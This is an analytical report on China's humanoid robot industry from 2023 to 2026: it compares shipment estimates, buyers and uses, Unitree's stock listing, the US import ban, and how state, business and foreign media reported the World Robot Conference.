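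The growth rate for 2026 is also less impressive than it looks. If UBTech sold 45 robots in the first half of 2025, it sold 1,034 in the second half, so the 921 it sold in the first half of 2026 were about 11 percent fewer than in the previous six months. The decline may only be seasonal. Still, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reported that management had raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series to 5,000, which would require more than 4,000 sales in the second half.

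Tesla fell short of the number of robots it advertised for 2025, according to two estimates. A sign next to its Optimus robot in 2024 said that over 1,000 more would be in the factory the next year. Tesla was more cautious with Reuters, mentioning only small volumes. CGTN (2026) cited estimates from the consultancy Omdia that Tesla and several other makers each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported a higher estimate from Counterpoint, which gave Tesla nearly 5 percent of the world market, or about 800 robots based on Counterpoint's total.

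Agibot outgrew its early plans more clearly than the other companies did. In August 2024 it planned to start delivering a batch of 300 robots that November, CNBC reported. It's unclear whether that batch was on time, but Omdia put Agibot's 2025 shipments at over 5,100. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted about 9,700 shipments, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count as over 8,600.

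The most pessimistic forecast came from Arjen Rao, an analyst at the LeadLeo Research Institute in China, who told Reuters that large-scale commercial application was probably at least 20 to 30 years away. If Rao meant sales, the forecast already looks wrong, because shipments have risen for two years. But Rao may have meant robots that are worth their cost in ordinary workplaces, and rising shipments don't establish that.

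### Doubling or tenfold growth?

At the 2025 conference, Unitree's Wang Xingxing forecast that humanoid shipments would double every year, while Galbot's Wang He expected tenfold growth. Growth so far has fallen between the two forecasts. Worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier according to Counterpoint, and more than five times according to IDC. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, about three times the 2025 total.

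These growth rates are measured against a very weak first half of 2025. IDC's figures imply about 4,700 shipments in that period, and IDC (2026) counted over 18,000 for the full year, so about 13,000 must have come in the second half. The nearly 25,000 shipments in early 2026 were a little less than double that second-half figure, which is still very fast growth.

According to Counterpoint, Galbot shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and ranked third in the world with about 5 percent of the market. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its prospectus as summarised in China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Some of the shipped robots had not yet passed customers' acceptance checks at the end of the year.

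In January 2026 Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, about a quarter below the company's own figure in the prospectus. On that estimate Agibot was the world leader, whereas Unitree claims first place. Outside counts of individual companies can therefore be off by a thousand robots or more, which makes rankings based on them unreliable when the leaders are this close.

### Did China ship 40,000 humanoids in six months?

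The largest shipment figure came out at the 2026 conference. An industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, claimed that China had shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, 97 percent of the world total (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

The 97 percent is plausible. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gave the same share nine days earlier, and IDC's figure for Chinese makers is 95 percent. A lower IDC figure of 77.9 percent seems to measure the share bought by customers in China, which is how Koetsier described it, though TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presented it as China's share of shipments.

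The figure of 40,000 is much harder to accept. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide, and IDC counted nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reported a lower estimate of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, but also a claim of over 30,000 from another Chinese industry alliance. China Economic Net noted that the committee's report didn't disclose how it counted shipments.

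One possible explanation is that the committee used a looser definition of a humanoid. The definition can change the count greatly. UBTech's accounts show that it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, but 16,123 "humanoid robots" of all kinds, a total it said made it first in the world. According to 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), UBTech's full-size category covers robots over 160 centimetres tall with a powerful onboard computer, and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, so the other 15,202 must fail at least one of these conditions.

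Counterpoint gave UBTech 4.4 percent of the market, or about 970 robots, so it evidently left out most of the 15,202. Adding UBTech's small robots would raise Counterpoint's world total to about 37,000 and close most of the gap with the committee's figure, though this doesn't prove that the committee counted them. Until the committee publishes its method, the 22,000 to 25,000 range is the better guide to how many substantial humanoids were shipped.

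### Who buys them, and for what?

A shipped robot may dance, stand in a laboratory or produce data to train other robots. Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres received about 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported by Koetsier. These data centres are the "data factories" that produce the training data.

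Counterpoint used different categories but reached a similar result. Entertainment, performance, data production and research together accounted for over 60 percent of shipments, and robots that serve or guide visitors for about 19 percent. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehouses for 5 percent. Based on Counterpoint's total, those last two shares amount to about 4,000 robots for industrial work worldwide, including those in trials.

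Entertainment is a real market, though not the one makers talk about most. Counterpoint found that companies renting out robots for shows in China widely used Agibot's small X2, and Agibot also supports a rental business called Sharebot. A robot that performs at weddings and shop openings can pay for itself even if it can't do household chores such as folding clothes, though this market may saturate once the novelty wears off.

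The state is a major customer. Chan cited Morgan Stanley's finding that Chinese orders exceeded 2 billion yuan in 2025 and that state-owned enterprises placed many of them, for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Xinhua reported that China had built over 70 training grounds for embodied AI by June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction. These sites may eventually make robots more useful, but for now they create demand that depends on public investment and lets makers sell robots before anyone has shown that factories want them.

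Some robots are also doing paid work. At the 2026 conference, Galaxea AI demonstrated a system for fetching goods that, according to Xinhua, was already running in warehouses in Beijing and other cities. Luo Tianqi, the company's finance chief, said that night orders were few but still required staff on shift, so it made economic sense to replace those workers with robots. This is convincing because a robot that is slower than a person can still be good enough when there are few orders.

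A representative at Galbot's stand told Liao that the company's S1 robots were deployed at the battery maker CATL, at Bosch and at car manufacturers (*China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*, 2026). Counterpoint described the work at CATL in March only as successful testing, though Galbot may have moved on from testing by August. Galbot's G1 also picks medicines for online pharmacy orders.

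Car factories were mostly still testing the robots in 2026. Xu Xiaolan of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told the conference that nearly ten large carmakers, including BYD and SAIC, were testing them for moving materials and loading parts. Wang Xingxing said Unitree's robots were being tested on car assembly lines and in its own factories. Household use was less advanced. In Beijing, Chan interviewed a customer of a cleaning service that sends a human cleaner along with a robot that sorts shoes and folds clothes.

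### Unitree's listing and the fear of a bubble

Unitree went public in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, the day the conference opened, and became the first humanoid robot maker on mainland China's stock market. Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026) reported that the shares, sold at 150.8 yuan, opened at 1,100 and closed at 845. The offering raised 6.099 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). That was about four times the financing the organisers reported for the whole 2025 conference.

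UBTech lost 789.8 million yuan in 2025, while Unitree made a profit of over 278 million yuan on revenue of 1.7 billion. But Unitree's offer price valued the company at 219 times its annual earnings, and the closing price valued it at over 1,200 times. Its revenue rose by 49 percent in the first half of 2026, which would be good for most companies but is slow for one valued so highly. Counterpoint estimated that Unitree shipped more humanoids in those six months than in all of 2025. If that is right, the average price of its humanoids probably fell a good deal, though this is uncertain because Unitree's revenue also includes sales of robot dogs.

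Warnings of a bubble began well before the listing. At the 2025 conference, an employee of a leading maker of wheeled humanoids told Caixin that the robots added no "incremental value" for now and that companies were competing excessively on cost. Cao Wei, a partner at Lanchi Ventures, which had invested in Agibot, said a bubble was starting to form and that some companies might drop out in the second half of 2026. A year earlier, Cao had told CNBC to expect a commercially viable factory use within one or two years. Another investor said that any company with less than 400 million yuan in revenue in 2025 wouldn't survive 2026.

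Later in 2025 the Chinese government also publicly warned of a bubble, Chan reported. The country had more than 140 humanoid makers and more than 330 models that year. China Economic Net cited an estimate of 14,400 Chinese shipments in 2025, of which Agibot, Unitree and UBTech accounted for about 11,700. That leaves an average of roughly 20 robots shipped by each of the other makers, hardly enough to support a factory.

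Production capacity has also exceeded orders. UBTech could make over 6,000 full-size humanoids a year by the end of 2025, nearly six times what it had sold that year. Matrix Robotics told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026, but it had about 1,000 orders and had built only a few hundred. Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners argued that makers can't really enter mass production without more demand, because the robots have so few uses.

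The makers reply that production must rise first, which will bring down costs, and that cheaper robots will then find more buyers. Matrix's founder, Allan Zhang, pointed to dangerous and repetitive jobs and to household chores in hundreds of millions of Chinese homes. The fall in prices supports the claim about costs, but whether cheaper robots find more buyers depends on what they can do. A factory that already has robotic arms for a task gains little from a cheap humanoid that does it more slowly. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) reported that higher sales had increased revenue, but that heavy research spending kept companies from making a profit.

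### The US import ban

On 28 July 2026, three weeks before that year's conference, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids, robot dogs and power inverters. It cited cybersecurity, national security and the risk of disrupted supplies. The rule covers all foreign producers, but China makes most of these robots.

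The US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots doesn't apply to everything already on sale. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said that it covers "new versions" of these imports (Chan, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). The FCC imposed the ban by adding the robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk (Chen, 2026, *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*). Existing models may therefore remain available for a while, but the exception will soon matter little because the industry replaces its models every year or so.

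Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, expected the ban to close off an important future market and shield US developers from price competition, but not to slow China's humanoid industry much overall. IDC's figures support that last prediction, since customers outside China bought only about 22 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and the United States was only one of those foreign markets. Individual companies may suffer more, such as Robot Era, which told Shi in 2025 that over half its orders came from abroad and that nine of the world's ten largest technology companies were customers.

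The US ban on foreign-made humanoids may also affect American developers. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported that the American chip maker Nvidia had presented a humanoid reference design in June for other developers to build on, with a body from Unitree.

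## How did Chinese and foreign media report the conference?

Chinese state media mostly presented the conference as a sign of national progress, while Chinese business media asked what the robots were good for and what they cost. Foreign media had a different main story each year: a race with Tesla in 2024, robots for sale in 2025 and a test of practical work in 2026. Each group had exceptions, and all three groups took most of their totals from the organisers.

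### One Xinhua text on several official sites

Official websites often republish the same article, so several pages can amount to a single report. On 11 August 2025 Xinhua, the state news agency, published a long article on that year's conference. The magazine Beijing Review reprinted it the next day, as did Xinhua's Silk Road site. The Chinese Academy of Engineering also posted it and credited it to People's Daily Online, although the text still had Xinhua's dateline. On 13 August the Beijing government's site ran sentences from it under a new title, *2025 World Robot Conference Showcases Embodied Intelligence Technology and Humanoid Robots* (2025), and credited them to Xinhua.

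The article described significant progress, "particularly in China", and quoted Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice-president, as saying that no other country could match China at making robots both cheap and efficient. Lebaredian was not a neutral observer, since Li and Krolicki had reported a year earlier that UBTech used Nvidia chips. But Xinhua also included Wang Xingxing's criticism of the robots' AI, so state media do print criticism of the technology, at least when it comes from a successful Chinese founder.

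The tone was similar in other years. In August 2023 a Xinhua headline credited China's robot industry with spurring "world economic recovery", but the article included no measurement of this effect. On 23 August 2024 the Beijing Municipal Government's *27 Humanoid Robots Made Their Debut Appearance at 2024 World Robot Conference* (2024) presented the number of humanoids as a record. Three days later CGTN (2024) reported that some industrial humanoids were close to mass production, and quoted UBTech's Jiao Jichao, who hoped robots would be as easy to get as smartphones within three to five years.

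By 2026 state media were also citing foreign reports as praise. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (24 August 2026) quoted the Spanish agency EFE on robots turning from "attention-grabbers" into workers. It also quoted Bloomberg, but that remark was about companies listing their shares and is not evidence of what the robots could do.

Xinhua's article and *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*, on the official site China.org.cn, gave conflicting figures for humanoid shipments within a day of each other. One of the figures was the disputed 40,000. State media evidently don't always check their figures against each other's.

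The sharpest criticism in official media came from a China Daily commentator in August 2025, in an article that BCCCI reposted as *Robot form not key for cost-effective business solutions* (2025). The commentator called the event a "humanoid circus" and worried that two-legged robots were taking resources away from duller problems. The commentator drew much of the argument from Jeff Burnstein, the head of an American automation association, who told the forum that commercial users don't care whether a machine is a humanoid. But the commentator's example of how to do it right was a Chinese company, Agibot, which had a deal to put nearly 100 wheeled robots into a car-parts maker's factories.

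### Business reporters and the question of usefulness

Chinese business reporters tended to begin with the questions a buyer would ask. In August 2024 Yicai's *Androids Dominate World Robot Conference in Beijing* gave the price (99,000 yuan), height and speed of Unitree's G1. In July 2025, shortly before that year's conference, Caixin's *China's Humanoid Hype Faces a Reality Check* cited Tencent's chief scientist, Zhang Zhengyou, who compared the state of humanoids to that of mobile phones before the first brick-sized models. On 15 August Caixin published Du and Ding's article under the headline claim that humanoid robots need a job. The technology outlet GeekPark compared three years of demonstrations and noted the blunders as well as the progress.

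*Robots get serious as firms race to find real‑world roles* (Li, 2025), written for the business site Jiemian, was more upbeat. Li described an opening-day queue nearly two kilometres long and noted that many exhibitors had built mock workplaces after months of argument over whether robots built for show were any use. Keenon Robotics' chief executive told Li that the company was aiming at narrow jobs such as bartending because the surroundings were simpler.

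These articles are more useful than the official ones for judging the industry, but they still need checking. Li attributed Unitree's boxing robots to another company. The AI-generated summary of Du and Ding's article on Caixin's website places the event in 2024, but the article is about the 2025 event.

### Tesla's motionless robot

Some foreign coverage in 2023 was admiring. Popular Science (2023) published a photo gallery of robots that had "dazzled onlookers". In 2024, reporters wrote about China's rivalry with Tesla. Li and Krolicki, writing for Reuters on 23 August, described China as chasing Tesla in humanoids after coming to dominate electric cars. Jiang, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, asked in a headline whether this was "China's own Tesla Optimus".

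The comparison with Tesla had some basis, but it left out much of the fair. Hu Debo, whose company Kepler was inspired by Tesla's Optimus robot, told Reuters that Optimus had a "catfish effect", meaning that a big newcomer pushes local companies to move faster. However, Reuters' *China robots conference spotlights the changing face of humanoids* (2024) was about cheap components. According to the version in VOI's *World Robot Conference In China Highlights Humanoid Face Changes*, one supplier moved its robot arms with air-driven plastic muscles and charged about a tenth of the usual price, while some executives warned that the industry's products still needed to become more reliable.

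Li and Krolicki saw Tesla's Optimus standing "mannequin-like" in a plexiglass box next to a Cybertruck. They wrote that Chinese humanoids that waved, walked or shrugged outdid it, but that it was still one of the most popular exhibits, and people crowded round to take photographs. CNBC also found it motionless and asked Tesla about it, but Tesla did not immediately reply.

Other sites then presented the display as a failure. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Optimus Robot Debuts at World Robot Conference* mocked the robot for not doing "any robot things" while Chinese humanoids around it played the zither and folded laundry. CNBC had mentioned folding only when describing Musk's claims about Optimus and an April promotional video for another humanoid, the Astribot S1, so Gizmodo may have mistakenly reported that it happened at the show. Gizmodo also left out CNBC's warnings that some of the Chinese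 robots were stiff and slow and that a person might have been controlling them. MobileSyrup's *Tesla robot arrives at Chinese robotics expo and does nothing*, which cited Gizmodo, repeated the claim about laundry.

Jalopnik's *Tesla's Optimus Robot Can't Even Compete At Trade Shows* had the harshest headline, but acknowledged that the reason for the display was unknown and might have been logistical. Quartz reprinted the piece. TechBullion's *Tesla's Optimus Faces Fierce Competition At Beijing Robot Conference* clumsily reworded CNBC's report, writing that the conference "discovered" 27 humanoids. Chinese coverage was kinder. Pandaily's *Tesla's Humanoid Robot "Optimus" Makes its Beijing Debut* (2024) simply described the robot and its joints, and the Beijing government's website pictured it among the attractions.

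CNBC did get one explanation from the investor Cao Wei, who said that Tesla's videos already showed the robot's abilities and that he would understand if the company didn't want to spend an engineer's time on demonstrations. Cao had no obvious reason to flatter Tesla, since his firm had invested in its rival Agibot, but he was guessing about another company's motives. The videos are also weak evidence of what Optimus can do. Gizmodo pointed out that a person just off camera was operating the robot in the video where it folds laundry.

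The mocking reports did not mention that Tesla had done the same thing seven weeks earlier. In *Tesla shows its humanoid robot Optimus at China AI conference*, Pan (2024) described an Optimus in Shanghai that stood behind glass and neither moved nor interacted with visitors. Caixin reported that Tesla showed a motionless one there again in July 2025. The Beijing display was therefore probably planned, rather than the result of a breakdown or a late change of mind. It does not show whether Optimus could have matched the robots around it.

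### The Ex-Robots performers

The other story that spread from the 2024 conference was about two women imitating robots. A clip from the stand of the animatronics company Ex-Robots showed them in pale futuristic costumes, moving stiffly and posing for cameras among the company's real machines. According to Oddity Central (2024), an X user posted the clip on 25 August, the last day of the conference, and described the women as "fake robot girls".

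Other accounts dropped that description and presented the women as robots. Globalbiz Outlook's *Humanoid robots look like actresses in suits at the World Robot Conference* repeated one post that took the clip as a sign of China's lead in humanoids, but said it couldn't confirm the video was genuine. Versions of the clip each got millions of views.

The correction came quickly, much of it from other users. Tangermann's *Chinese Company Busted Showing Off Humanoid Robots That Actually Have Humans Inside* credited the reporter Byron Wan with pointing out the two humans and described a photograph of one of them eating lunch. X readers also attached a note to a misleading post, saying that the original had clearly called the robots fake. Tangermann's headline introduced a new error, since nobody was inside a robot. TweakTown's *Company busted showing off humanoid robots with humans inside of them*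 copied the error.

The fact-checker Black Dot Research rated the claim false on 29 August in *Does this video show sophisticated, life-like robots at robot conference in Beijing?* (2024). The company's real robots were fixed to base plates and could move only their arms and, in a basic way, their faces. The walking figures in the video blinked and changed expression much more naturally. Black Dot Research also found a make-up artist's behind-the-scenes footage, in which the "robots" waved at the camera.

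Ex-Robots' intentions are less clear. The Taiwanese technology site KOC relayed an allegation from a widely followed X account that Ex-Robots hadn't clearly told visitors the models were human, and that visitors had groped them as a result. KOC noted that the company had stayed silent and that Chinese coverage seemed sparse. Attendees said online that Ex-Robots had paid the women, but Black Dot Research couldn't get official confirmation of this.

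This looks more like a promotional act than a planned fraud, because assistants wiped the women's sweat and fixed their make-up in front of visitors, and the make-up artist published the preparations. But a company that puts people among lifelike machines and has them move like machines must expect some visitors to be fooled, and a sign would have prevented that.

### The Robot Mall press tour

On 6 August 2025, two days before that year's conference and the opening of Robot Mall, the store's managers gave journalists a tour, described as an "organised media tour" in Reuters' photo captions and as a press tour in an AFP caption in The Star's *Shopping for a robot?* (2025). The resulting articles were mostly about shopping. Reuters' *Beijing robot store stocks Einstein replicas, chess partners, in AI leadership push* (2025) opened with a question about whether readers fancied a robot chess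 partner or a robotic dog. The BBC's *Life-like robots for sale to the public as China opens new store* (2025) repeated a remark about robots entering "thousands of households" that the store's director, Wang Yifan, had made to Reuters. The remark made the store sound as if it was aimed at households, although its main purpose was to reach business customers.

During the tour, a humanoid figure of Qin Shi Huang, China's first emperor, fell to the floor, and a Reuters photographer photographed staff moving it. TRT World's *China unveils world's first humanoid robot store in AI leadership push* (2025) opened with the picture and mentioned the fall only in the caption. The BBC ran the picture with a caption about how many brands the store represented. None of these articles explains why the figure fell, so the fall isn't good evidence of how well walking robots balance.

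AP's *China Opens All-Service Robot Store* (2025) was more probing. Its reporter called the store a "government-run facility" and described a café robot that was supposed to separate rubbish from dishes. The robot picked up a cup, swung to one side and held the cup in the air until a worker reset the software. Global Times, writing about the same store and restaurant, said humanoids in daily life were "just around the corner".

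On the tour, a group of journalists saw the same rooms and robots and met the same director on the same day, before there were any customers to interview. Most of them reported much the same story, although AP's article shows that the tour didn't prevent critical reporting.

### The 2026 test

By 2026 foreign reporters mainly wanted to know whether the robots were worth their cost. Reuters raised the question on opening day in an article carried by AsiaOne as *Beyond marathons and backflips, China's robots face a commercial test* (2026) and by the Bahraini site GDN Online. It cited an estimate from the Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities that an industrial humanoid would have to cost about 160,000 yuan, including maintenance, to pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who earned 80,000 yuan a year. The actual price was typically 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to the Berlin think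 tank MERICS. By the same calculation, a robot at those prices would take roughly four to six years to pay for itself, assuming it did all of the worker's job. Georg Stieler, a robotics analyst, expected 50 to 70 percent of the humanoids made that year to be used to collect training data.

Other reports were less demanding. Tilton's article for the German broadcaster DW, *Chinese robot makers turn humanoid hype into useful work* (2026), was close to the organisers' message. On 22 August, Tilton also repeated their early forecast of the number of new products, although People's Daily Online had reported a much higher count two days earlier. Reuters and Global Times' *World Robot Conference opens in Beijing on Wednesday, showcasing real-world uses* (2026) had both used the same forecast on opening day, so a total in a foreign report isn't necessarily independent of the organisers.

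### Confusion with the Humanoid Robot Games

In 2025 the World Humanoid Robot Games began two days after the conference closed, so the two events were easy to tell apart. In 2026 they overlapped on 22 and 23 August, and reports began to combine them. Xinhua's article of 24 August presented the conference, the Games and Unitree's stock market listing as a single week of success. It included a 100-metre run at the Games by Tien Kung Ultra, a robot from the same Tiangong family as the conference's host robot, which finished in 9.39 seconds. Three days later CNA's *China's robots are leaving the exhibition floor. Now comes the hard part* (2026) listed both events as keywords.

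The China Daily commentator who listed racing among the conference's main attractions in 2025 may also have confused the conference with the Games. The BBC in 2025 and Reuters in 2026 distinguished between the two events. The venue usually identifies the event, since the 2026 Games took place at the National Speed Skating Oval, across the city from the conference halls. The robot that fell onto the judges' table while lifting a weight, in Atlas News' *L055-CHINA JUEGOS MUNDIAL ROBOTS LUNES* (2026), was also at the Games.

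Confusing the conference with the Games matters most for claims about autonomy. Xinhua reported that many events at the Games ran without remote control, but people controlled both robots in the conference's kickboxing final.

### What each kind of report can establish

Official pages are good evidence of what the organisers announced, who spoke and what companies claimed. In 2026, Xinhua wrote that Galbot's robots sorted medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies, but it attributed the number to Galbot, so the article is evidence only that the company made the claim.

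Reporters at the conference can also describe what a robot did at a particular moment. Global Times described a stand in 2026 with more than 30 screens, each showing a live feed from a different Chinese city. The robots on screen included one in police uniform at a crossing, one in a car showroom and one on patrol. The newspaper concluded that these robots were "at work". Its reporters saw the screens, and the feeds suggest that robots were standing in those places. But a robot at a crossing may be directing traffic or only gesturing, and a few minutes of video won't show how often someone has to restart it.

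Reports of failures need the same caution, since AP's café robot getting stuck once doesn't give a failure rate. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warned that a robot shown doing a task in a demonstration may not be able to do it reliably. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, added that a dancing humanoid misleads people more than a dancing robot arm does, because they assume that something with a human shape has other human abilities. To judge reliability, a buyer would need records from weeks of work in one place, preferably kept by a customer.
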